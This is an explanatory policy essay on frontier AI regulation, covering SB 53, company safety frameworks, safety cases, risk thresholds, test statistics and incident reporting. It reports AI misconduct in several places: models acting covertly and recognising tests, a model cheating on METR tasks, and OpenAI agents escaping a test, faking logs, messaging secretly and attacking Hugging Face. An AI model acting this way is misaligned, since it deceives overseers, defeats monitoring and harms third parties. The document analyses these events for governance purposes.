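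A state could try to enforce the commitment that, before release, a High model must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the associated risk of severe harm. If OpenAI had released the model with no cyber safeguards, the Attorney General would have had a simple case, since the company had rated the model High. If the safeguards existed but were weak, the case would depend on the word "sufficiently". Under the framework, OpenAI's leadership judges whether safeguards are sufficient, so the state would have to show that leadership had not really made that judgement or that the judgement was indefensible.

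SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework as protocols for managing catastrophic risks. A cyberattack counts towards catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight or evades someone's control, so an attack in which a criminal closely directs the model may not count. OpenAI could therefore argue that some of its cyber commitments are not legally part of its framework, even though they appear in the same document. Safeguards against a model that acts on its own fit the definition much better, and the first public dispute under the law was about those safeguards.

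### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

Within days of the release, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken its framework and therefore SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the group's argument that the framework requires additional safeguards for models with High cyber capability, meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project saw no sign that OpenAI had put these safeguards in place before the release.

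OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. The company said a model needs the additional safeguards only if it combines High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card. It also said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed.

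Critics disputed both parts of this reply. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. It also doubted that OpenAI could prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing long tasks. OpenAI acknowledged that it relied on proxies because it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

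The critics have the stronger argument about timing. A framework can bind a developer only if its meaning is settled before the developer has a model to release. Otherwise, the developer can resolve any ambiguity in the document that accompanies the launch and choose the reading that suits it. The public evidence on autonomy is weaker for both sides, because a high rank on a public benchmark does not show that a model has crossed OpenAI's undefined threshold, and proxy tests do not show that the model is below it.

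A court would first have to decide whose reading of the framework to adopt. In contract disputes, American courts often interpret unclear wording against the party that wrote it. But they tend to give defendants the benefit of the doubt when a statute imposes a penalty, and OpenAI could point to what its own experts judged at the time. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) had already remarked in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it was legally unclear what would count as a violation of a developer's own framework.

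No ruling has resolved the question. In February the Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. By early December 2026 the state had apparently not announced a finding on the claim.

California's Attorney General did sue OpenAI in November 2026, over a different episode. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Department of Justice accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit brings claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.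 OpenAI told CBS News that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem every major laboratory had identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The Unfair Competition Law, a general consumer and business law that long predates frontier AI, covers misleading business statements. A developer that exaggerates its safety may therefore face a suit even where SB 53's narrow definition of catastrophic risk would not apply. Among other things, SB 53 adds the framework, which gives the state specific statements to test.

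### How much the frameworks promise

The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute concerned one unclear passage. Stelling and colleagues assessed whole frameworks and found this kind of problem nearly everywhere. They covered the 12 companies that had published frameworks after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, where developers made voluntary safety commitments. They scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores.

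Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best practice found at any of the 12 for every criterion, was 54%.

| What the criteria cover | Median score | Peer ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
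| Governing the process | 20% | 75% |

The gap is largest for governance, where companies could copy arrangements from other industries. Only Anthropic described in detail a role like that of an executive responsible for risk, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Even the best scores for risk analysis were low, but this is harder to blame on individual companies because some of the methods may not exist yet.

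The most damaging findings for enforcement concern vague wording, because a state cannot easily prove that a company broke a promise to "consider" something. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words like "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Many companies promised to develop safeguards later, particularly against loss of control.

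The percentages rate the companies' documents, and a company may do more or less than its framework promises. The criteria mostly record whether a commitment is present, with little weight on how good it is, and someone else might have scored the same passage differently. Siméon Campos, one of the study's authors, proposed the benchmark with others, so 100% represents what they think a framework should contain. Nobody has shown that a company at 54% would be three times as safe as one at 18%. All of these frameworks also predate the first year of SB 53. Still, anyone can check the quotations, and the vague wording would be a problem for an enforcer under any scoring system.

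SB 53 could make the wording of safety plans vaguer, in line with Coglianese and Lazer's warning about firms that plan less. A developer now faces a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking a precise promise but none for making a vague one. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law set a low floor, requiring developers only to adopt a plan of their choice, communicate honestly about it and change it when needed. A company that finds even this difficult can weaken its obligations by rewriting the plan.

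Developers sometimes weaken their plans. Stelling and colleagues found revisions that had made commitments less specific or less strong without a clear justification, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Such changes can be sensible, since a test may turn out not to measure anything useful. SB 53 at least requires developers to publish a justification, but this does not prevent several companies from weakening their frameworks one after another, each citing the previous company's change.

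Whether publicity is enough to counter this depends on whether people with some power over the company read the frameworks, such as large customers, investors or the staff it wants to hire. California has some influence too. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list how detailed frameworks should be among the choices the state faces as it starts to implement the law. Clear guidance could narrow the gap between developers that write precise frameworks and those that write vague ones, though the statute gives the Attorney General no express penalty for a framework that covers every topic badly.

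### Making the developer argue its case

A safety case would address vague promises by shifting the burden of proof to the developer. Under a framework law, the developer promises to follow certain procedures, and the state must show that it did not. With a safety case, the developer must argue from evidence that a particular system poses an acceptable risk. If a regulator must accept that argument before the system may operate, a developer whose case is unclear does not get permission.

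Stelling and colleagues describe three kinds of argument that developers typically make in safety cases for frontier AI. Developers can argue that the model lacks the dangerous capability (inability), that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had the capability and tried to use it (control), or that the model is unlikely to attempt the harm (alignment).

Suppose a developer wants to show that a coding model will not carry out cyberattacks on its own. It would divide this main claim into smaller ones, for instance that the model cannot work unsupervised for more than a few hours, that monitoring would detect an attempt, and that staff could stop the model in time. Each claim needs evidence, such as test results or a drill. The developer must also state its assumptions, for example that the model did not deliberately underperform on the tests. A reviewer can then challenge a specific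 claim or assumption and, if it fails, see which conclusions depend on it.

OpenAI's defence of GPT-5.3-Codex was essentially a short inability argument that the model lacked long-range autonomy and so did not need the additional safeguards. In a safety case, the company would have had to explain why its proxy tests were good enough to support that claim without a definitive measure. SB 53 does not require such a safety case, only summaries of assessments and their results, so the burden of dealing with the lack of a definitive measure falls mostly on the Attorney General.

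Inability arguments become harder to make as models improve, so developers will have to rely more on control and alignment arguments, for which the evidence is less mature. A control argument needs tests in which someone tries hard to defeat the safeguards, and nobody yet knows how to verify from tests that a model would behave the same way when it had a real opportunity to cause harm. A regulator that insisted on a convincing safety case for the most capable models might therefore have to refuse permission for a long time, or accept weak arguments.

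### What happened when other industries had to plan

The best evidence on required planning comes from pollution regulation. During the 1990s, 14 American states had planning laws for toxic chemicals, and most, like the Massachusetts law, did not force plants to carry out their plans. Bennear (2007), in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, compared changes in toxic releases at just over 31,000 plants in states with and without these laws. She estimated that the laws reduced releases by roughly 30%, and found that plants subject to them were more likely to take steps to prevent pollution at its source. But she could detect the effect for only about six years after a state adopted its law.

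Thirty per cent is a large effect for a law that mostly requires firms to plan. The effect may have faded because planning drew managers' attention to savings they had overlooked, such as wasted solvent, and the plants eventually ran out of cheap improvements. Part of the reduction may also be an artefact of the data. Plants had to report a chemical only if they used more than a certain amount, so a plant that dropped just below the threshold seemed to have stopped releasing it. In a later paper on Massachusetts, *What Do We Really Know?* (2008), Bennear estimated that this could account for as much as 40% of the decline in reported releases there.

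Frontier AI lacks some of the conditions that helped these laws work. Safeguards that delay a model seldom pay for themselves, whereas using less solvent does. Most large developers had also written frameworks before SB 53, so they may already have found the cheap improvements. Bennear could measure the laws' effect in pounds of chemicals, but an equally large effect on catastrophic risk could go unnoticed.

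Offshore oil is closer to frontier AI in that its most important accidents are rare. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began to require every offshore installation to have a safety case, which the regulator must accept before the installation may operate. In *Key Programme 3*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (2007) reported on inspections of nearly 100 installations, about 40% of the total, between 2004 and 2007. Inspectors found wide variation in how well companies maintained the equipment that prevents major accidents, sometimes between installations of the same company. Confusing records of overdue maintenance often kept managers from understanding the real condition of their plant.

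The regulator's on-site inspections showed that an operator can have an accepted safety case and still let the equipment that the case depends on deteriorate. The inspections had no comparison group, so we cannot infer from them whether the installations were safer than they would have been without safety cases.

A safety case can also be wrong from the start. In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the report of the official inquiry, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger that caused the fire. The contractor, BAE Systems, had finished the work with about 40% of the hazards still open and 30% unclassified. Many of those involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm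 it. An AI developer with a popular model and no disasters so far could easily make the same assumption, and a regulator that reads only the finished document might share it.

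## Performance targets and risk thresholds

A regulator that doubts its ability to judge a developer's plan could turn to performance-based regulation, which sets the required result and lets the firm choose the method. The regulator would need a measurable quantity, a limit on it, and a test of whether a firm is within the limit. The test result also has to correspond to the harm the regulator cares about, or firms will meet the limit without making the public safer. Aviation and nuclear power come closest to meeting these conditions, although regulators in both industries rely on numerical targets less than people often assume.

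### One in a billion flight hours

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sorts possible failures of an airliner's systems by how severe their effects would be. Its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives a rough upper limit on the average probability of each kind of failure.

| Type of failure | Typical effect | Upper limit per flight hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
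| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The last figure comes from the British regulators who certified Concorde. In the 1960s they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that faults in the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of these, so they wanted Concorde's systems to cause fewer than one severe accident per 10 million hours. Adding up every hazard to check this total was impractical. Instead, they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share of the limit, which is one per billion flight hours.

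One failure in a billion hours is too rare to test for, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flight, so engineers calculate a system's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts. Suppose an aircraft loses its controls only if two hydraulic systems fail in the same hour, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, multiplying the two rates gives one loss of control in 10 billion hours, well within the limit. But if one in every 1,000 failures of the first system has a cause that also disables the second, such as a fire, the aircraft loses its controls about once in 100 million hours, ten times as often as the limit allows. The FAA therefore expects manufacturers to search for shared causes, including mistakes in design and maintenance.

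An aircraft must do more than meet the probability limits to be approved. As a rule, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is, and a favorable calculation does not count if experience shows that the failure happens. The FAA does not apply the limits to evacuation equipment, because too many factors affect an evacuation to calculate a probability. It instead requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations. For complex systems that depend on software, it also looks at how the manufacturer specified, built and checked them. A frontier model is more like evacuation equipment or these complex systems than like a mechanical part such as a hydraulic pump.

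### One in 10,000 reactor-years

In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set the goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the average nearby resident's risk of sudden accidental death, with a similar goal for deaths from cancer. Whether a plant meets these goals depends partly on what happens after the core melts, which is very hard to predict. In 1990 the Commission therefore approved a benchmark for an earlier event, core damage, which should occur no more than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. For a fleet of 100 reactors, this would mean about one such accident a century.

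Seven years later, the Commission considered making the benchmark one of its fundamental goals. *Elevation of the Core Damage Frequency Objective* (Callan, 1997) gave the staff's view. A core-damage goal was less uncertain than the health goals, and the public might find it easier to understand. But it was also stricter, so some plants that met the health goals would fail it. On its own, it could lead plants to neglect containment, the barrier that keeps radioactive material inside after an accident. The staff's draft guidance therefore paired it with a limit on large early releases of radioactive material.

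Callan also described an earlier limit on large releases, which the staff had abandoned in 1993 because they could not define a "large release" without making the limit much stricter than the health goals. Yearly averages also hid short periods of much higher risk, for example during some kinds of maintenance. The Commission had originally meant the goals for judging its own regulations, and did not treat meeting them as proof that a particular plant was safe. Callan recommended postponing the decision.

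### Decades of failure data

Core damage is too rare for analysts to measure its frequency directly, so they estimate it from smaller failures that happen more often. Idaho National Laboratory's *Industry Average Parameter Estimates* covers events such as pumps failing to start and equipment being out of service for maintenance. American plants have generally become more reliable since the 1980s, so analysts must keep updating the rates. Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt (2021) published the third update, with data through 2020.

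Even this record is too small for studying failures in which one cause disables several safety systems, because a single country sees too few of them. *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project*, by Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, describes how countries pool their operating experience to learn about these failures.

AI developers have no comparable record. They replace their models every few months, so data on an old model may be a poor guide to the new one. No one can divide a model into parts with known failure rates and multiply those rates together. Researchers can test the safeguards around a model separately, but a capable model might get past several of them in the same way, much as one fire can disable two hydraulic systems.

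### The thresholds that exist for AI

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) notes that 27 countries and the EU also said they intended to define such thresholds before the next summit, in France. That summit ended in February 2025 without any agreed thresholds, which left the companies to set their own.

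A threshold could be a level of risk, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a model contributes to more than 1,000 deaths. This would be the closest equivalent to aviation's limit. But Raman and colleagues point out that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and may produce a very wide range instead of a clear threshold. Developers mostly use capability thresholds, such as OpenAI's High level for cyberattacks. Raman and colleagues call capability an imperfect proxy for risk. But capability, like core damage, comes before the harm and is easier to assess.

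A capability threshold also shares the weakness that Callan saw in a core-damage goal, since it does not by itself set a standard for safeguards. In the approach that Stelling and colleagues use as their benchmark, developers would pair each measure of risk with a measure of control. If a model scored above a certain level on a test of hacking skill, for example, its safeguards would have to stop a certain share of attacks. The developer would then have to show that safeguards this effective would keep the remaining risk from such a model below a stated tolerance. A developer that states no tolerance still sets one through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders can't easily tell what it is.

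In the EU Code of Practice, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to define measurable, though not necessarily numerical, tiers of capability for each of the four risks that all signatories must consider. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. Signatories must also leave a safety margin, because tests may miss some of what a model can do and attackers may get around the safeguards.

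The developer chooses the tiers and the margin. CSET considers it critical that developers do so in advance, so that they cannot adjust their tolerance just before a release. This protection is limited because a developer can revise its framework if it records how and why, and the Code does not require the AI Office to agree to the new tiers.

The Code exempts a model from outside evaluation if it is at least as safe as an earlier one. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant capability benchmarks. A developer usually wants its model to score well, but here a low score can spare it an outside evaluation. The European Commission requires signatories to allow for measurement error, though this would not stop a developer from putting little effort into bringing out the model's abilities.

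Company frameworks contain a few numbers too. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared five of these frameworks with the Code's rules on risk acceptance. One of them, xAI's framework of August 2025, allowed the company to release a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological weapons. It also required the model to lie less than half the time on a test of honesty, which is a precise threshold but a very lenient one.

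| Threshold | Form | Who sets it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute above which a law applies | Number | Legislators |
| Capability thresholds in company frameworks | Mostly descriptions | Developer |
| Risk tiers in the EU Code | Measurable, but may be descriptions | Developer |
| Minimum outside attacker in the EU Code | Numbers for team size and budget | The Code's drafters |
| xAI's limit on answers to restricted queries | Number | Developer |

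The compute figures do not specify how safe a model must be. Of the other targets and thresholds, only the one for the outside attacker is a number set by someone other than the developer.

Governments could take over more of this work. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) discusses tiers based on the harm a system is expected to cause, with specific safeguards for each. It argues that defining an unacceptable level forces people to decide how much risk they will accept. Raman and colleagues want developers, governments and others to deliberate over thresholds together, and would accept "good, not perfect" ones. Someone still has to choose the figure, without an accident rate like the one the Concorde regulators started from.

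### How many tests it takes

Suppose a regulator did choose a figure, and capped how often a model's safeguards may fail when someone makes a dangerous request. Call the true failure rate p. If the tests are independent, the chance that n of them show no failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%, because a higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

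p ≈ 3/n

for large n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

Sixty tests without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 20. Supporting 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 tests, and 1 in a million takes 3 million. To support aviation's target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, a manufacturer would have to fly 3 billion hours without one. A single failure in n tests raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the tester would need roughly 4,700 tests to support 1 in 1,000.

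A large AI developer can run three million short prompts by having software send them and grade the answers. If the grading software misses half of the failures, the bound doubles. Tests in which a model works on its own for hours are much more expensive. Even with short prompts, running enough tests is easier than meeting the formula's assumptions that the tests are independent and resemble what the model will face in use.

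Attackers violate the second assumption because they look for requests that the safeguard fails to block. An attacker who succeeds once in 1,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 3,000. The attacker can then reuse the successful wording or post it online, and the safeguard may fail almost every time someone copies it. A safeguard can therefore pass 3,000 randomly chosen tests and still fail within days of release. Testers can learn more by measuring how long skilled people take to break the safeguard, but the result depends on whom they hire.

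Correlated tests violate the first assumption. If a developer writes 100 versions of each of 30 dangerous questions, and the model treats all versions of a question alike, the 3,000 tests contain only 30 independent ones, and the upper bound is about 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 1,000. Usually the results for different versions will be only partly correlated. Survey statisticians handle this by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of versions per question and r is the correlation between their results. With a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 tests count as about 59 independent tests, which gives a bound of roughly 1 in 20. This is only a rough guide, since r cannot be estimated from a run of tests without failures.

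### When the test changes the result

The approaches described so far rely on a model or product behaving in the test as it would in use. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that used signals such as speed and steering to detect an official emissions test. The cars turned their emission controls fully on during the test and reduced them on the road, where they released up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

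The regulators had a measurable pollutant, a legal limit and a standard test, but software could recognise the test because it was predictable. Researchers from West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by driving the cars with portable instruments on board. The EU later added road tests to its approval process. Such cheating is a reason to measure under real conditions as well, but it doesn't show that emission limits are useless.

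An AI model can recognise a test without anyone having programmed it to. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI published a study of training meant to stop models from acting covertly, for instance by withholding information from their users. After the training, OpenAI's o3 model acted covertly in 0.4% of tests, down from 13%. But the models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, more often after the training than before, and they acted covertly less often when they believed this. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better recognition of tests, but the researchers could not determine how much.

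Volkswagen's engineers knew that their cars behaved differently on the road than in emissions tests, but an AI developer whose model recognises tests may be as misled as the regulator. Penalties for cheating would therefore do little to solve the problem. The nearest equivalent to a road test is studying what models do in real use, but a regulator cannot wait for real use to find out whether a model would help with a biological weapon.

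A model can also distort a test by cheating at the task. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In June 2026 METR estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol if runs with cheating counted as failures, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider the figures robust, and had said in May that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

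If a law had required extra safeguards for models with a time horizon above 40 hours, whether GPT-5.6 Sol needed them would have depended on how cheating was scored. A regulator could fix the scoring rule in advance, but the right rule is not obvious. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring whether a model does useful work. It could be a mistake for a safety threshold, because a model that finds an unauthorised way to its goal may be showing the ability and inclination that the threshold is meant to detect.

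### Narrower targets that can be checked now

Supporters of performance targets can reply that regulators could start by setting limits on things that are easy to measure, such as how quickly a developer fixes known security flaws, rather than starting with catastrophes. In 2019, for example, the US government's cybersecurity agency ordered federal agencies to fix critical flaws in systems connected to the internet within 15 days. An inspector could check whether AI developers met a similar deadline by comparing the dates in their records. The EU Code requires regular software updates but sets no deadline for them.

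Regulators could also limit how often safeguards fail, if an outside tester keeps the test questions secret and replaces them regularly. A result might be that fewer than 1 in 100 of the tested attacks succeeded. For the reasons above, this would not predict how well the safeguards would hold up against a determined attacker, but it would show whether a new version was worse than the last one. The Code requires signatories to test their safeguards against attempts to get around them, but it sets no maximum failure rate.

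Security levels define how strong an attacker a developer's defences must withstand. The research organisation RAND proposed five such levels in 2024, covering attackers from amateurs to the most capable states. The Code similarly sets a minimum outside attacker, the team of about ten professionals. This is probably the closest rule in the four regimes to a true performance target, since developers may substitute their own security measures.

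A developer could test its defences by hiring a team to attack them. If the team failed in a single test, the developer could conclude with 95% confidence only that an attacker's chance of success is at most 95%. The team's account of which defences stopped it would be more useful than the pass.

These targets would make some conduct easier to check, but they cover only a small part of the danger. A developer could fix every flaw within a week and still release a model that escapes its control. Firms also tend to focus on what is measured, so a regulator that set only targets that are easy to check might draw staff away from harder problems.

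California, New York and Illinois set no limits of this kind. But California holds large developers to their published frameworks, so a number in a framework becomes a legal limit. The state could hold xAI to its limit of 1 in 20 for restricted queries while that figure remained in the company's framework, and a few hundred prompts would be enough to check compliance. But xAI decides which queries count as restricted, and the law doesn't let the state require a stricter figure.

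## Reporting duties

Regulators learn how a developer's models behave mostly from the developer itself. California's SB 53 creates four channels for this information. Developers publish a report when they release a model, send the state confidential summaries of the risks of using models internally, and notify the state of critical safety incidents. Employees can also take concerns to the authorities. Information sent through one channel may never reach the people who read another.

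### Public reports at release

Large developers must summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. The California Legislature also requires every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to provide a shorter report on basics such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require the risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which should make it easier to compare companies.

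No official has to approve these reports. Customers and researchers can use them as they like, and the Attorney General can sue a large developer if a report is misleading.

Under SB 53, the duty to publish starts when a developer deploys a model, defined as making it available to a third party. Giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count as deployment. A company can therefore use a model internally for months, for example to write code for its successor, before it has to publish anything about it.

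### Summaries of risk from internal use

Confidential reports partly fill this gap. Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The developer may choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. Under New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer may use another schedule only if the oversight office agrees.

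The word "any" leaves a gap because SB 53 does not specify how often developers must assess internal risks. A developer's framework must describe how it assesses these risks, so a company that never assessed them would probably violate the law, but one that did so only rarely might not.

An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public. Late amendments required confidential summaries instead, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Developers now submit these summaries through a secure portal, which Cal OES describes on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Cal OES must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know, and the public cannot obtain the summaries through a records request.

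It is less clear what California's office can do with the summaries of internal use. SB 53 expressly lets it pass incident reports and employee disclosures to the governor, the Legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but does not list the summaries. The office would therefore have to work out whether it could forward an alarming one. New York's law lets its office share both incident reports and summaries, and directs it to consider sending them to the Attorney General. California's office also lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

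The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations opposed the quarterly summaries in a joint letter quoted in the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). They called the schedule unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might get hold of the information. The worry is reasonable, since a file on the internal weaknesses of several AI companies would be worth stealing, but it is a stronger reason to protect the file well than to not collect the summaries.

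### Which incidents developers must report

California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident. It covers four kinds of event:

- **Access to weights:** someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), or alters or removes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophic harm:** harm results from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.
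- **Loss of control:** loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception:** a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

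The EU Code of Practice sorts serious incidents by type of harm and sets a different deadline for each. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice Key Takeaways* lists limits of two days and five days among these deadlines. Signatories must also report if they reasonably suspect that their model caused the harm, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

| Regime | Reportable event | Deadline | Clock starts when the developer | Recipient |
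| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | The four events above | 15 days | Discovers the incident | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | The same four | 72 hours | Determines that an incident occurred, or has enough facts to reasonably believe so | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same four | 72 hours | Has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred | State emergency management agency and Attorney General |
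| All three states | An incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | Discovers the risk | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Learns of its model's involvement | AI Office |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights and cyberattacks | 5 days | Learns of its model's involvement | AI Office |
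| EU Code | A person's death | 10 days | Learns of its model's involvement | AI Office |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | Learns of its model's involvement | AI Office |

The business groups complained that a company may not know all the facts within 15 days. This objection is weak, because a report to California needs only the date, why the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use, and the developer can amend it later. Under the EU Code, developers are likewise expected to update their initial report at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, then submit a final report within 60 days.

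Members of the public can also report incidents to the states. Officials must review the developers' reports but don't have to review the public's. California's emergency office must produce a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information, starting on 1 January 2027. New York's first report is due a year later, and Illinois's a year after that.

Federal law might eventually replace some of these rules. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would set a 24-hour deadline for reporting critical incidents and create a uniform national standard, according to the National Law Review. The state laws already let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead if the state has designated it as equivalent or stricter.

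### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, less than a year after SB 53 was signed, and the attack tested these definitions. According to METR's review, about 1,200 agents shared an unauthorised message board during a cybersecurity test, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, METR's review, Mission Local (a San Francisco news site) and The Indian Express.

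| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| May | OpenAI detects irregular activity |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible |
| 31 July | European Commission officials say that OpenAI had briefed them before the news became public |
| 10 August | California's emergency office says that SB 53 did not require a report |
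| 26 August | METR and Redwood Research publish their reviews |

The victim announced the attack four days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents. Every deadline in the earlier table is counted from when the developer learns of an incident, so a shorter deadline would not have helped during those four days. If the event had been reportable and the reporting period had started on 20 July, OpenAI would have had until 23 July under the New York and Illinois rules (neither of which applied yet), 25 July under the EU Code and 4 August in California.

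At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Mission Local does not say which part of the definition he relied on, but for most parts it is clear whether the hack qualified.

The agents had escaped the company's control, which is the core of the loss-of-control category, but that category covers only events "causing death or bodily injury", and nobody died or was injured. The same condition would have excluded any access to model weights. The agents also carried out a cyberattack and evaded their developer, which are two of the kinds of conduct listed in the catastrophic-harm category, but the damage was nowhere near 50 deaths or $1 billion.

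The deception category is harder to rule out, because it does not require injury. According to METR, the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs looks like a deceptive technique for subverting a developer's monitoring. It happened during an evaluation, but the law exempts only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was testing whether its agents could hack, which is not obviously a test designed to make them deceive OpenAI.

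The remaining requirement is that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI could argue that agents trying to do well on a test were far from causing a catastrophe. The other side could argue that hundreds of agents cooperating in a real attack and hiding what they are doing are the warning sign the legislators had in mind. I expect reasonable lawyers to disagree, so Snow's conclusion is much less certain for deception than for loss of control. He also stated it 16 days before METR published its account of the faked logs.

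The emergency office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This is true, but few cybersecurity incidents involve a developer's own agents escaping and attacking another company.

### How the definition became so narrow

The Legislature added the injury requirement late in the process, in September 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists an amendment from that month that limited certain categories of incident "to those that actually result in harm". An online explainer, *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, says that this amendment added the words "death or bodily injury" to the categories for access to weights and loss of control. Without those words, OpenAI would have had to report its agents' escape even if they had never reached Hugging Face.

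Without a harm requirement, the law could have brought the emergency office many trivial reports, because AI agents often do things nobody asked for and SB 53 does not define loss of control. But legislators could have excluded trivial events and still covered this event, for example by including any unauthorised access to another organisation's systems.

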